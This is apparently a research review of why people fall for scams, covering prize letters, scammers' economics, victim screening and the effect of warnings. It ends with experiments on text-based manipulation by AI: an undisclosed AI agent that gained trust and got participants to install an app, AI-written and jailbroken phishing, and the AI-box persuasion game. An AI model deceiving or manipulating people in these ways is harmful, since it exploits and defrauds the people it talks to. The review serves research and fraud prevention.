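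### A mock prize letter

Researchers mailed 10,000 mock prize letters, each with a questionnaire and a prepaid envelope, and counted how many questionnaires came back. Half the letters went to a general mailing list and half to a commercial list of people who had reportedly taken part in postal lotteries. The eight versions of the letter varied in prize size (large or moderate), appearance (official or plain), and whether they included emotional triggers.

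Of the 5,000 people who saw the explanation of the research first, 422 (8.4 percent) returned the questionnaire. Of the 5,000 who saw the prize letter first, 525 (10.5 percent) did, a difference too large to be due to chance. The researchers concluded that something resembling a scam got more attention than a polite request from a university. The plainest version, with the smaller prize, drew the most replies (148, compared with 109 to 128 for the others), but the differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

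The 10.5 percent who responded knowingly returned a research questionnaire, not money or bank details, so this figure is not the share of people who would answer a scam.

About 15 percent of those who replied said they had responded to a scam before. The most consistent result was that these people rated themselves more likely than the others to respond to this one, and disliked it less, whichever version they received. They still thought they were fairly unlikely to respond. Some of the difference may come from honesty, since people who admit to answering one scam may also be more willing to admit that another tempts them.

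### What people say they would do

Many more people express interest when a researcher asks them. Wood, Liu and colleagues, in *Call to Claim your Prize*, wrote a sweepstakes letter based on 25 real ones from active cases in Los Angeles. They paid American adults 50 cents each to read it online and rate how likely they were to call an "activation number" to claim the prize.

In the first experiment, 211 people each read one of four versions of a letter. It named either well-known shops or an unnamed vendor as the source of the reader's details, and either set a deadline or asked for a prompt reply. The researchers expected 5 to 10 percent to show interest, but 49 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to ring. The four versions did not differ reliably in how many people they attracted.

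When asked about the risks, 61 percent of participants said the letter might be a scam. Since 49 percent were willing to ring, at least 10 percent of participants must have been willing to ring even though they had named that risk.

In the second experiment, 291 people read a letter about a $50,000 prize that asked for no activation fee, a $5 fee or a $100 fee. This time 26 percent were willing to call. Average willingness, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.2 without a fee, 2.5 with the $5 fee and 2.4 with the $100 fee. A fee made people less willing to call, but its size made no reliable difference. That may be because people only had to imagine paying it.

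In both experiments, people with less education were more willing to call. In the first, education accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in willingness, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.17, which is close to the −0.13 between education and susceptibility in the Chicago questionnaire. People's ratings of their own skill with numbers did not predict their answers.

Wood and colleagues accept that fewer people might respond outside the study. Participants were paid to read a letter that many would have thrown away, and the link with a university may have made it seem more trustworthy. The Chicago experiment observed behaviour and found that 16.4 percent engaged without scepticism, though the researchers tried several times to reach each person.

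### Why an implausible letter can be profitable

The rate for a real mass email is probably far lower. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, guesses that 1 person in 10,000, or fewer, would go through with a Nigerian email scam. He wanted to know why the senders mention a country that many readers already associate with fraud, when they are making up the story and could just as easily name a different one. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51 percent of the emails gave Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 percent gave another West African country.

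Herley's explanation is that emails cost almost nothing to send, but replies take time to deal with. Someone who exchanges messages for two weeks and then backs out has cost the scammer two weeks of work. An absurd letter discourages these people from replying at all. It also loses some people who would have paid, but the scammer can still come out ahead. In slightly simplified notation, Herley's formula for the expected return is

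Expected return = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

- **N** is the number of people the scammer approaches.
- **d** is the share of them who would pay if the scammer pursued them.
- **t** is the share of those payers who reply to the letter.
- **f** is the share of non-payers who reply.
- **G** is the gain from each payer, after costs.
- **C** is the cost of each wasted reply.

Suppose a scammer emails 1,000,000 people, of whom 1 in 10,000 would pay. Each payer brings in $2,000, and each reply from someone who won't pay costs the scammer $20. A plausible email draws replies from 90 percent of payers and 1 percent of everyone else. An implausible email draws replies from 30 percent of payers and 0.05 percent of everyone else.

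| | Plausible letter | Implausible letter |
|---|---|---|
| Payers who reply (out of 100) | 90 | 30 |
| Gain from payers | $180,000 | $60,000 |
| Non-payers who reply (out of 999,900) | 9,999 | 500 |
| Cost of wasted replies | $199,980 | $9,999 |
| Return | −$19,980 | $50,001 |

A scammer who sends the implausible letter gets a third as many victims but makes about $50,000, while one who sends the plausible letter loses about $20,000. These figures are illustrative. Herley uses $20 as an example cost per attack, but he had no data on how many payers and non-payers reply to each kind of letter.

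The implausible letter is also less risky for a scammer with little money. If the scammer can afford only 50 wasted replies, the chance that none of the first 50 people pays is about 64 percent with the plausible letter and 5 percent with the implausible one. Herley makes the same argument with different numbers and concludes that a scammer on a fixed budget has to be especially cautious about whom to pursue.

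Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The plausible letter earns more if more than about 1 person in 6,300 would pay, instead of 1 in 10,000, or if a wasted reply costs less than about 0.6 percent of the gain from a payer. That limit is about $12.60 when a payer brings in $2,000 and about $316 when a payer brings in $50,000.

The argument is a model of what would be profitable, which is not evidence that scammers think this way. They may mention Nigeria because they copy letters that do. Herley's count of emails probably includes too many obvious scams, because it relies on a catalogue of emails that people submitted after recognising them as scams.

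There is better evidence that traditional letters put most people off. *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* (Jakobsson, 2015) tested how people judged the risks of different emails. About 6 percent gave what Jakobsson classed as a naive answer about a traditional Nigerian scam, compared with 56 percent for a more complex, targeted scam. Jakobsson also reports that Nigerian scams were becoming more targeted, which made them believable to more people and increased their yield. This is compatible with Herley's model, because if a scammer chooses recipients well, a larger share of them would pay, and a plausible letter becomes worth sending.

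### Screening after the first reply

Romance-baiting scams usually begin with something ordinary, such as a text that seems meant for somebody else or a friendly comment on a post. Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) say in *Victim as a Service* that mass-produced scams generally take less than $2,000 from each victim. Scams that build trust over weeks, as romance baiting does, can take tens or hundreds of thousands. In Herley's model, gains of that size make a plausible opening worthwhile, provided the scammer doesn't spend weeks on everyone who answers.

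Spokoyny and colleagues suggest that even a dull opening probably selects for more vulnerable people, since most recipients have no reason to answer a stranger. Scammers can then learn more from the conversation. The researchers built a system that uses a language model to pose as a potential victim, and they describe a 28-day exchange with one scammer. The scammer wrote, "Your posts are interesting! Hahaha, following you!", and over the next few days asked for the target's age, occupation and routine. Such questions sound like small talk, but the answers also indicate how much money a person has and when they are free to chat. After five days the scammer suggested moving to another messaging app, where Bitcoin came up, and on day 12 pressed the target to install a trading app.

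People who have worked in the scam industry describe this screening as part of the job. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Most of the 115 low-level scammers they interviewed were survivors of human trafficking, and the other 30 insiders included team leaders, managers and money launderers. One trafficking survivor said workers had to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and the team then decided whether to continue.

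According to the insiders, operators look for people who have money and show signs of being easy to manipulate, such as loneliness, eagerness for contact, quick replies and little scepticism. They drop people who have limited means, rarely answer, keep raising doubts or fail to form a bond. Most of the labour goes into conversation. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff worked on first contact and building trust, and senior staff took over only to extract the money.

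Neither list includes intelligence. For a scammer, a well-paid professional who replies promptly and asks few awkward questions is a better prospect than a poorer person who does the same. This may be one reason victims of large investment frauds are often well educated, even if education makes people no easier to deceive.

Because scammers screen the people who reply, a person can also avoid a scam without recognising it. A scammer may stop contacting someone who replies once a week or keeps asking why a stranger is being so friendly. The victims researchers interview are people scammers chose to keep pursuing, so they are not typical of everyone who answered the first message.

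The interviews have limits. Gressel and colleagues found participants through charities, survivor networks and other contacts, and took notes instead of recording, to protect the participants. The insiders could describe which targets they dropped, but nobody followed up to see whether those people would have paid. Even so, the accounts are direct evidence that some scammers select their targets, which Herley could only infer from the wording of emails.

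If replies became cheap enough, scammers would have less reason to drop doubtful or slow targets early. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. They had not seen software run a whole scam, and said that trafficked workers still cost less than automated access to a model.

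### Lists of past victims

A scammer can skip much of this screening by contacting people who have responded before. The Office of Fair Trading's experience strongly suggested that people who fall for one scam are more likely to hear from other scammers, because their names go on what the trade calls a "suckers list". Wood and colleagues write that even people who only make contact with a scammer often end up on these lists, and that scammers buy and sell their details.

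Herley's formula shows why the names are valuable. If a scammer gains $2,000 from each person who pays and loses $20 on each who doesn't, pursuing everyone on a list is profitable when more than about 1 in 100 would pay (20 ÷ 2,020). Suppose the scammer buys the names of 1,000 past victims, 5 percent of whom would pay again. Pursuing all of them brings in $100,000 from 50 payers and loses $19,000 on the other 950. The return is $81,000 before the cost of the list, which is more than the implausible letter earned from a million strangers.

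Herley suggests that people who have fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for a recovery scam. People on a victim list have shown that they had money and could send it, and many want it back. Scammers can also use legitimate marketing lists. The Exeter researchers easily bought a list of postal lottery players for their experiment.

### Are most people hard to fool?

If only 1 person in 10,000 pays, people may be hard to deceive. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes this argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday*, in a passage that asator quotes in *Warum so viele Betrüger behaupten, dass sie nigerianische Prinzen sind*. Mercier accepts Herley's explanation of the absurd letters and adds that scammers send them because most people are not gullible. If people were generally gullible, he argues, scammers could send plausible letters and catch many more victims.

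The worked example supports this reasoning. If 1 person in 1,000 would pay, with everything else unchanged, the plausible letter would earn about $1.6 million and the implausible one about $590,000. But Mercier's conclusion depends on Herley being right about why the letters are absurd, and it applies to only one kind of scam. The fact that few people will pay a stranger who claims to have a fortune in Nigeria is weak evidence of how they would respond to months of affectionate messages or a convincing fake call from their bank.

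The Exeter researchers estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the population is particularly vulnerable to scams. This range is similar to the shares of people in their own studies who had responded to scams. In the two questionnaire surveys, 10 and 11 percent called themselves victims, or 13 and 20 percent when people who had nearly been victims are included. In the mail experiment, 15.5 percent had responded to a scam at some time.

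None of these samples represents the population well. People with experience of scams may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about them, and half the letters in the mail experiment went to supposed lottery players. About 147 of the people who returned questionnaires had responded to a scam before. If none of the people who ignored the letter had ever done so, the figure for everyone on the mailing lists would be only about 1.5 percent. The true figure is probably higher, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

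Mercier and the Exeter researchers could both be right, because a person who is hard to fool with any one message may still pay if enough messages arrive. Someone who receives two scam messages a day, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying each time, has about a 7 percent chance of paying at least once in a year. That is close to the 6.5 percent of British adults who fell victim to a mass-marketed scam each year, according to the Office of Fair Trading's 2006 research.

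A small vulnerable group could produce almost the same total. If 15 percent of people have a 1 in 1,500 chance of paying each time and nobody else ever pays, the average response rate is still 1 in 10,000, and about 6 percent of the population pays in a year. The response rate to a single mailing is therefore not enough to tell whether everyone is slightly vulnerable or a minority is much more vulnerable.

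Repeat victims provide a better test of whether some people are more susceptible than others. People who paid last year would have a 7 percent chance of paying again this year if everyone had the same risk, and a 39 percent chance if only the vulnerable 15 percent ever paid. Earlier research for the Office of Fair Trading put the real figure at 30 percent within twelve months, much closer to the second figure. But victim lists could produce a similar rate even if everyone were equally susceptible. If victims receive five times as many scam messages once their names are on a list, their chance of paying again is about 31 percent.

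### A lasting trait or a passing state?

The Exeter researchers suspected that victims are more open to persuasion in general, which would be a lasting trait. They thought exceptional persuadability might explain why some people fall for scams repeatedly, though probably along with other factors such as cognitive impairment.

Some of their evidence suggests that vulnerability changes. People who had nearly been victims reported more errors of judgement than actual victims did, though the difference was small and based on very few near victims. The researchers wondered whether losing money had made the victims more careful. In the mail experiment, however, people who had responded to scams before were more interested in responding again.

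A single survey cannot show whether vulnerability to scams is a lasting trait or a temporary state. It would find 10 percent of people vulnerable if one person in ten were vulnerable throughout life, but also if everyone were vulnerable for a tenth of their life, perhaps after a bereavement or the loss of a job. In the second case, nobody is permanently safe. Psychologists Simons and Chabris take a view closer to this in *Nobody's Fool*. They call advance-fee letters "deliberately incredible", but argue that everyone can be fooled some of the time.

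Several findings are consistent with the idea that susceptibility is temporary, but they don't establish it. In the later Australian study, repeat victims were more likely to have had a relationship breakdown in the previous five years. Simon, who lost $800,000, had gone online for company after his wife died. Such life events are hard to interpret. Bereavement may have made Simon easier to persuade, but it also led him to a place where scammers look for victims. Similarly, someone who loses a job will read more job advertisements, including fake ones.

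Wood and colleagues found that loneliness did not predict willingness to ring the activation number in either experiment, and neither employment nor marital status did in the first. But these are crude measures of a crisis. Employment status does not show whether somebody lost a job last month or has been out of work for years, and a group with an average age of 35 is unlikely to include many widowed people.

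To settle the question, researchers would need to test the same people several times, before and after such events, and record how many scams reached them. The timing of repeat frauds would also help. If vulnerability is a lasting trait, the risk of another loss should stay high for many years. If it is a passing state, the risk should fall as the person recovers. If victim lists are responsible for the repeat frauds, the risk should drop when the person changes their phone number and email address.

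Scammers don't need to know which explanation is right. Operators in scam compounds look for loneliness and quick replies, so they are judging how a person seems that week. Most people ignore a scammer's message in an ordinary month, but scammers send so many that some arrive in a bad one. An intelligence test taken in an ordinary month may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same person will respond in a bad one.

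## What stops people from being defrauded?

Scam operators look for lonely people who reply quickly, and survey evidence suggests they have good reason to. For *Does One Size Fit All?*, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,375 people in the United States and Canada who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau's Scam Tracker website. About 650 had ignored the scammer. Of the 719 who had responded, 307 lost money, with a median loss of $650.

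In most types of scam, people were more likely to respond or lose money if they had not heard of the scam before, were lonely, or thought the scammer seemed official. Other risk factors depended on the type of scam and on whether the researchers looked at who responded or who went on to lose money.

| Type of scam | More likely to respond | More likely to lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity (prizes, investments, romance) | Lonely people, past victims | Men, people who had been to college, people with higher incomes, people without emergency savings, people who chose to tell nobody |
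| Threat (fake tax demands, tech support) | Lonely people | Lonely people, people who rated their own money skills highly, people with nobody to consult |
| Purchase (goods that don't exist) | No clear group | Lonely people, people with nobody to consult |
| Phishing (messages that steal personal details) | People who had not been to college, people who were not white | Too few losses to analyse |

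Loneliness made people more likely to respond to opportunity scams, but not more likely to lose money in them. Going to college seemed to protect people from phishing, but people who had been to college were more likely to lose money in opportunity scams. People who scored well on financial literacy questions were less likely to lose money in opportunity scams. The report is inconsistent about whether they were also less likely to lose money in scams that used threats.

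Having heard of a scam reduced vulnerability by up to 86 percent. That figure is probably too high for the general population, because everyone in the survey had recognised and reported a scam at some point, and people who report scams are likely to know more about them than people who just hang up. But knowledge of scams also mattered in the Chicago experiment and the Dutch survey of risk factors, which recruited people in other ways.

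### What near-victims noticed

The Dutch survey also asked people to describe a fraud attempt that had failed and explain why they had not lost money. *In their own words* (2023) analyses the answers of 934 of these near-victims, who could give more than one reason:

- **Knowledge of fraud:** 69 percent recognised the attempt, often at once, from things like the sender's address or a request that a real bank would never make.
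- **Factual mistakes:** 28 percent noticed something that was wrong, such as a bill for a parcel they had not ordered.
- **Distrust:** 26 percent felt that something was off, often without saying what.
- **Personal rules:** 12 percent had a rule such as never paying strangers by email.
- **Knowledge of a person:** 7 percent knew that the supposed sender would not behave that way.

The last reason was much more common, at 47 percent, when the scammer posed as a friend or relative. One person wrote, "my daughter would never ask me for money". Recognising that scam required knowing the daughter rather than great reasoning ability.

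Only 5.5 percent of near-victims contacted other people, 4 percent looked for information themselves, and 2.2 percent contacted their bank or card company. Two people contacted the police. A few escaped by luck, because a link did not work or, in one case, because they had no money.

Victims answered differently from near-victims. Of the 393 victims who answered questions about their most important loss, 78 percent had noticed nothing wrong. Among the 222 who suggested a way to prevent it, the most common suggestion was to look for more information (25 percent), which near-victims had rarely needed to do. Near-victims most often described phishing, while more than half of the victims who thought the fraud was preventable had bought something online. A fake shop that looks real may show fewer signs of fraud than a phishing message.

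The researchers also looked at whether the near-victims had lost money or personal details to any fraud that year. Of those who had relied on some form of knowledge during the failed attempt, 15 percent had lost something, compared with 36 percent of the others. The rate was 27 percent among people who had checked information and 17 percent among everyone else, and the researchers conclude that checking was associated with higher risk. But they counted only people who had not also relied on knowledge as checkers. The checkers' rate was lower than the 36 percent among all those who had not relied on knowledge, so the result is not a reason to stop checking.

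### Warnings before a scam

Surveys cannot show whether knowing about fraud protects people, because those who already know about it may differ in other ways. In the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues tested this on people who had previously fallen for telemarketing scams. Older volunteers phoned some participants to warn them about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called with a mock offer of a federal grant and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice for a $279 service fee. A control group received the offer without a warning.

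Some of the warnings described the scam in the mock offer, and others described a different one. Both made people less likely to accept without question. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, although it mainly led more people to accept with doubts. Those people would still have received the invoice, so a real scammer would have had another chance to persuade them.

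In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video about investment fraud techniques, read the same information as text, or receive no training. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to invest in several offers, some of them fraudulent.

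| Willingness to invest in fraudulent offers | Immediately | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Both, the second as a reminder after three months | – | 5.2 |

The training reduced people's willingness to invest in fraudulent offers by about 40 percent at first, but the effect of a single session had disappeared six months later. Among people who also received a reminder, willingness was still 9.5 percent lower than in the untrained group. The reminder did not put people off genuine investments, and it worked about as well on fraudulent offers they had not seen before. The experiment tested only investment offers, so it does not show whether the training would help someone facing a romance scam. It also measured what people said they would do, without requiring them to spend any money.

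The reminder's benefit came almost entirely from participants in the top two-thirds of cognitive ability, with no detectable effect in the bottom third. Within that bottom third, people who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money on the fraudulent offers than people with no training did. Intelligence may protect people partly by helping them use warnings, and a written campaign could widen the gap between more and less able people.

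One trial also targeted actual fraud. In *Calling all fraud fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) worked with the United States Postal Inspection Service to mail warnings intended to stop victims from being defrauded again. An earlier report by much of the same team, *A fraud awareness mail campaign significantly reduces rates of revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), found that the campaign reduced repeat victimization among older victims.

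### Phishing training at work

Employers can measure behaviour by sending staff fake phishing emails and counting who clicks. The largest recent trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, covered more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation over eight months in 2023. Employees who clicked saw either one of four kinds of training page or, for comparison, an error page that taught nothing.

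Phishing training reduced employees' average failure rate by only 2 percent, and how recently they had completed their annual security course made no difference. The email itself mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients and others more than 30 percent.

One reason is that people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive version were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may already be more careful.

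The median failure rate for a single round was 10 percent, but more than 56 percent of employees clicked at least once over the whole trial. If every employee had a 10 percent chance of clicking on each of eight monthly emails, about the same share, 57 percent, would click at least once (1 − 0.9⁸). Someone who ignores one fake email may not have received the one that would fool them.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that voluntary training did not help and may have made people more susceptible. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues report a much better result from mandatory training. They sent more than 13,000 fake emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies, and successful attacks fell by half within six months. But everyone who fell for an email received the training, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails' success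 rates also ranged from 0 to 36 percent, so less convincing emails in later months could have produced the same fall.

These trials are better evidence about how people first respond to a message than about confidence scams as a whole, because no participant spent weeks getting to know the sender.

### Intervention from outside

Another person can sometimes stop a payment even when the victim believes the scammer. Among the Dutch near-victims, banks stopped a transaction in seven cases and a card company in one. In the Scam Tracker survey, people were less likely to lose money in a purchase scam if somebody had tried to intervene. This does not prove that the intervention worked, because people with attentive relatives may differ from people without them.

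The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people while they are being scammed. According to the Associated Press, it has stopped about 8,500 people from falling for scams. The number who lost less money because of it is probably smaller, since some would presumably have become suspicious or run out of money anyway.

A payment can be delayed without first convincing the victim that it is a scam. The delay gives relatives, bank staff or the police time to look into the story, and removes some of the pressure of a false deadline. In Singapore, police can temporarily restrict a person's bank transfers if they believe that person is being scammed, and officers work alongside bank staff in a national anti-scam centre. Since late 2024, financial firms in the United Kingdom have generally had to reimburse customers tricked into sending money, which gives them a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments.

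Delaying a payment is more likely to stop a scam call that impersonates the bank and relies on panic than a romance scam. A romance scammer has often been in contact with the victim for months and can use the delay to explain away the bank's questions.

### Why victims ignore warnings

A warning is easy to dismiss if it seems meant for someone else. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 Chinese scam victims aged 18 to 25, all university students or graduates. Nine had seen a warning from the payment platform before they paid. Some skipped it because they thought it was a general notice or a software fault. Others wondered why it had appeared, but two asked the scammer about it and four came up with their own explanations.

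Victims may also have been sure they would recognise a scam. In Japan, scammers phone older people and pretend to be a relative in trouble. *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* cites a finding that 95.2 percent of victims of this scam had thought it would not happen to them. Someone that confident has little reason to think a general warning applies to the call they are on.

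Some victims do seek advice but get an unclear answer. The British financial regulator, the FCA, found that investment fraud victims had questioned the fraudster, done their own research and spoken to relatives, professionals and the regulator, but the ambiguous information they received supported the fraud. Someone who hopes an investment is real can easily take "we have no record of a problem" as approval.

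Wen and colleagues used their interviews to write more specific warnings, then tested them on Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. Two of the researchers worked for Ant Group, the company behind it. The standard warning told users to beware of fraud, while one of the new versions said the current transaction was very likely to be deceptive. That version reduced the rate of fraud after a warning from 0.24 to 0.13 percent. These figures assume the published rates are percentages, the only reading that fits the paper's significance tests.

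The fall of almost half is impressive for a change of wording, but the warning also discouraged safe payments. The share of warnings that users correctly ignored fell from 94.6 to 90.4 percent, which meant about 38 fewer safe payments for each fraud prevented. If false alarms are this common, people will learn to ignore even a well-written warning.

### How much susceptibility can change

Some people are persistently easier to fool than others, but it may still be possible to help them. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 staff at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for those who had not. Either clicking once made people more likely to click again, or these people were more likely to click all along.

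Hydari and colleagues conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between people. They estimate that a click and the training page that followed it together raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The raw gap was about 10.8 points, so lasting differences could account for anywhere from about a third to most of it. Those differences may include things that can change, such as technical knowledge or a high-pressure job.

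The training page did not reliably protect people even against similar tricks. Clicking on one email raised the chance of clicking on the next, especially when both used similar forms of persuasion. But some training pages largely removed this effect, particularly those that explained how the email had played on emotions or mental shortcuts, and those that encouraged people to report suspicious messages.

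People may become easier to defraud when they are under stress. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022), an American survey, found that fraud victims reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for other people. Losing money to fraud can cause some of these events, such as debt or divorce, and the victims had also encountered 58 percent more scams. But if stress does make people easier to defraud, a warning has to be fresh in their minds when the stress begins. In Burke and colleagues' experiment, the effect of a single warning had worn off within six months.

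## How is manipulation through text tested, and what have the tests found?

Researchers cannot take people's savings in an experiment, so they measure less harmful effects of persuasion, such as a changed opinion, a click on a link or a small donation. In most recent experiments, the persuader is an AI system that communicates only by text.

### The AI-box experiment

The best-known early test was a role-playing game. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that a dangerous AI could do harm even if people kept it on an isolated computer and only exchanged text with it. To test this, he played the AI in text chats with volunteer "gatekeepers", who tried not to let it out. By his account, he persuaded some gatekeepers and failed with others. The players kept the transcripts secret.

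Outsiders therefore cannot check what happened in the games. Only a handful were played, the gatekeepers had volunteered, and releasing an imaginary AI harmed nobody. The gatekeepers also knew that somebody was about to try to persuade them and had clear instructions to refuse. Most scam victims have neither advantage, and neither did most participants in the later experiments.

### A week of messages with an undisclosed AI

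Gressel and colleagues, who also interviewed workers from scam compounds, ran the experiment that most resembles a confidence scam. They presented it in 2026 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Participants believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was an AI agent, a program that used language models to write messages, keep track of earlier conversations and start new ones.

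Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks. They offered friendly conversation and emotional support, but no romance. All contact was by text, and the researchers asked participants to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform used in a real scam. Participants then answered questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner, before learning that one was an AI.

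Twenty-two people, aged 18 to over 65, completed the experiment. On average, they trusted the AI more than the human. The difference was clear for overall trust (p = 0.007) and emotional trust (p = 0.004), but chance could explain the smaller difference in how reliable they thought each partner was (p = 0.076). Participants sent the AI between 70 and 80 percent of their messages, and one described it as "a very good listener". About ten people (46 percent) installed the app that the AI recommended, and about four (18 percent) installed the one that the human recommended.

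Gressel and colleagues call that difference significant, but with so few people, its significance depends on how many installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.03. If at least one of the four installed only the human's app, the p-value is about 0.07 or higher, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The two partners also recommended different apps and gave different reasons for installing them. The AI suggested a productivity app and the human suggested a puzzle app, so some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping the apps for half the participants.

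The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Real scammers may have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence, so Gressel and colleagues expect them to do better. The researchers made the chats part of the staff's regular work so that they would be available, but the agent could answer at any time and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Participants may therefore have trusted the agent more partly because it gave them more attention. An agent that gives this much attention to every target would still be useful to a scammer, but the experiment doesn't show that AI writes more persuasively than an experienced criminal.

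Ten of the 32 people who began the main study withdrew, which the researchers attribute to a lack of time or interest. Their withdrawal probably makes both compliance rates too high, but it does not obviously favour the AI, because they left both partners at once. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been about 31 percent for the AI and 13 percent for the human.

The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and GPT-4o, from 2024, so the results may understate what newer models can do. Participants were required to chat daily, so the experiment skipped the stage at which most people ignore a stranger's message. Because nobody received the request on the first day, the experiment cannot show how much the week of conversation contributed to compliance.

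A few participants had moments of doubt. One asked her partner whether he was using AI to reply, but believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, the participant accepted a simple excuse. Yet once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

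Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It also fits Levine's theory that people presume honesty until something makes them suspicious. Participants may have had enough evidence all along but no reason to look for it. Their task at the end was also easier, because they were comparing two partners, one of whom had to be an AI, rather than judging a single partner who might be one.

### AI-written phishing

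Phishing experiments measure only the first response to a message, but they are easier to run with more people. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study at Brigham Young University of spear phishing, which is phishing that uses details about a particular person. In one widely reported result from the study, AI-written messages fooled people 28 percent of the time and human-written ones 21 percent. A journal published a revised version of the paper in August 2026.

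The 25 participants gave the researchers information about their jobs, hobbies and recent social media posts. Each then received 12 printed text messages written for them personally, six by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages from most to least convincing and marked the point above which they would click. The researchers had not yet told them that the messages were simulated phishing.

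Participants said they would click on 28.0 percent of the GPT-4 messages and 21.3 percent of the students' messages. The 6.7-point difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2.9-point advantage for the students to a 16.3-point advantage for GPT-4. The average rankings were almost identical. The study therefore shows neither that GPT-4 was more convincing nor that the two were equally convincing.

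The students were also weak opponents, undergraduates who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages for extra credit. The researchers removed the worst attempts, keeping 246 of 363, but the remaining messages do not show what a professional scammer could write.

The topic of the message made a clearer difference. Participants would have clicked on 38 percent of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19 percent of those about hobbies and 17 percent of those about social media posts. They did no better than chance at telling which messages came from GPT-4.

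The news outlet KSL reported the 28 and 21 percent as the share of people "fooled", although nobody in the study clicked on anything. It also reported that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times as likely to get a click as messages from a generic organisation. That figure appears to come from a second, larger study by the same team. It is a ratio of odds, so reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference.

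In the second study, *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails. Participants knew the emails were simulated, and for each one they chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. They chose to open the link 32 percent of the time when the email mentioned only their workplace, and 43 percent when it could also draw on their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project.

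More detail made a message more convincing only if the detail was right. One participant rejected a message about lesson plans because the job did not involve any. Others became suspicious of emailed requests that would normally come by phone or office chat. Like the Dutch near-victims who knew how their relatives behaved, these participants spotted the deception because they knew their own circumstances.

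In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) measured real clicks on AI-written phishing emails. They sent one to three emails to each of 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11 percent) clicked. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar volunteers could plausibly be between 6 and 18 percent.

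The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more cautious. A click led straight to a page explaining the study, so nobody knows how many would have entered a password or sent money. The trial shows that AI-written emails can get some older people to click, but it doesn't show that they work better than ordinary phishing, because the researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison.

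### AI against expert persuaders

Much larger experiments have compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The research team included members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on a British policy issue. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human arguing for that position, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

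The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of an online panel to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many made a second attempt after two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

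| Human persuaders | Increase in agreement over the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
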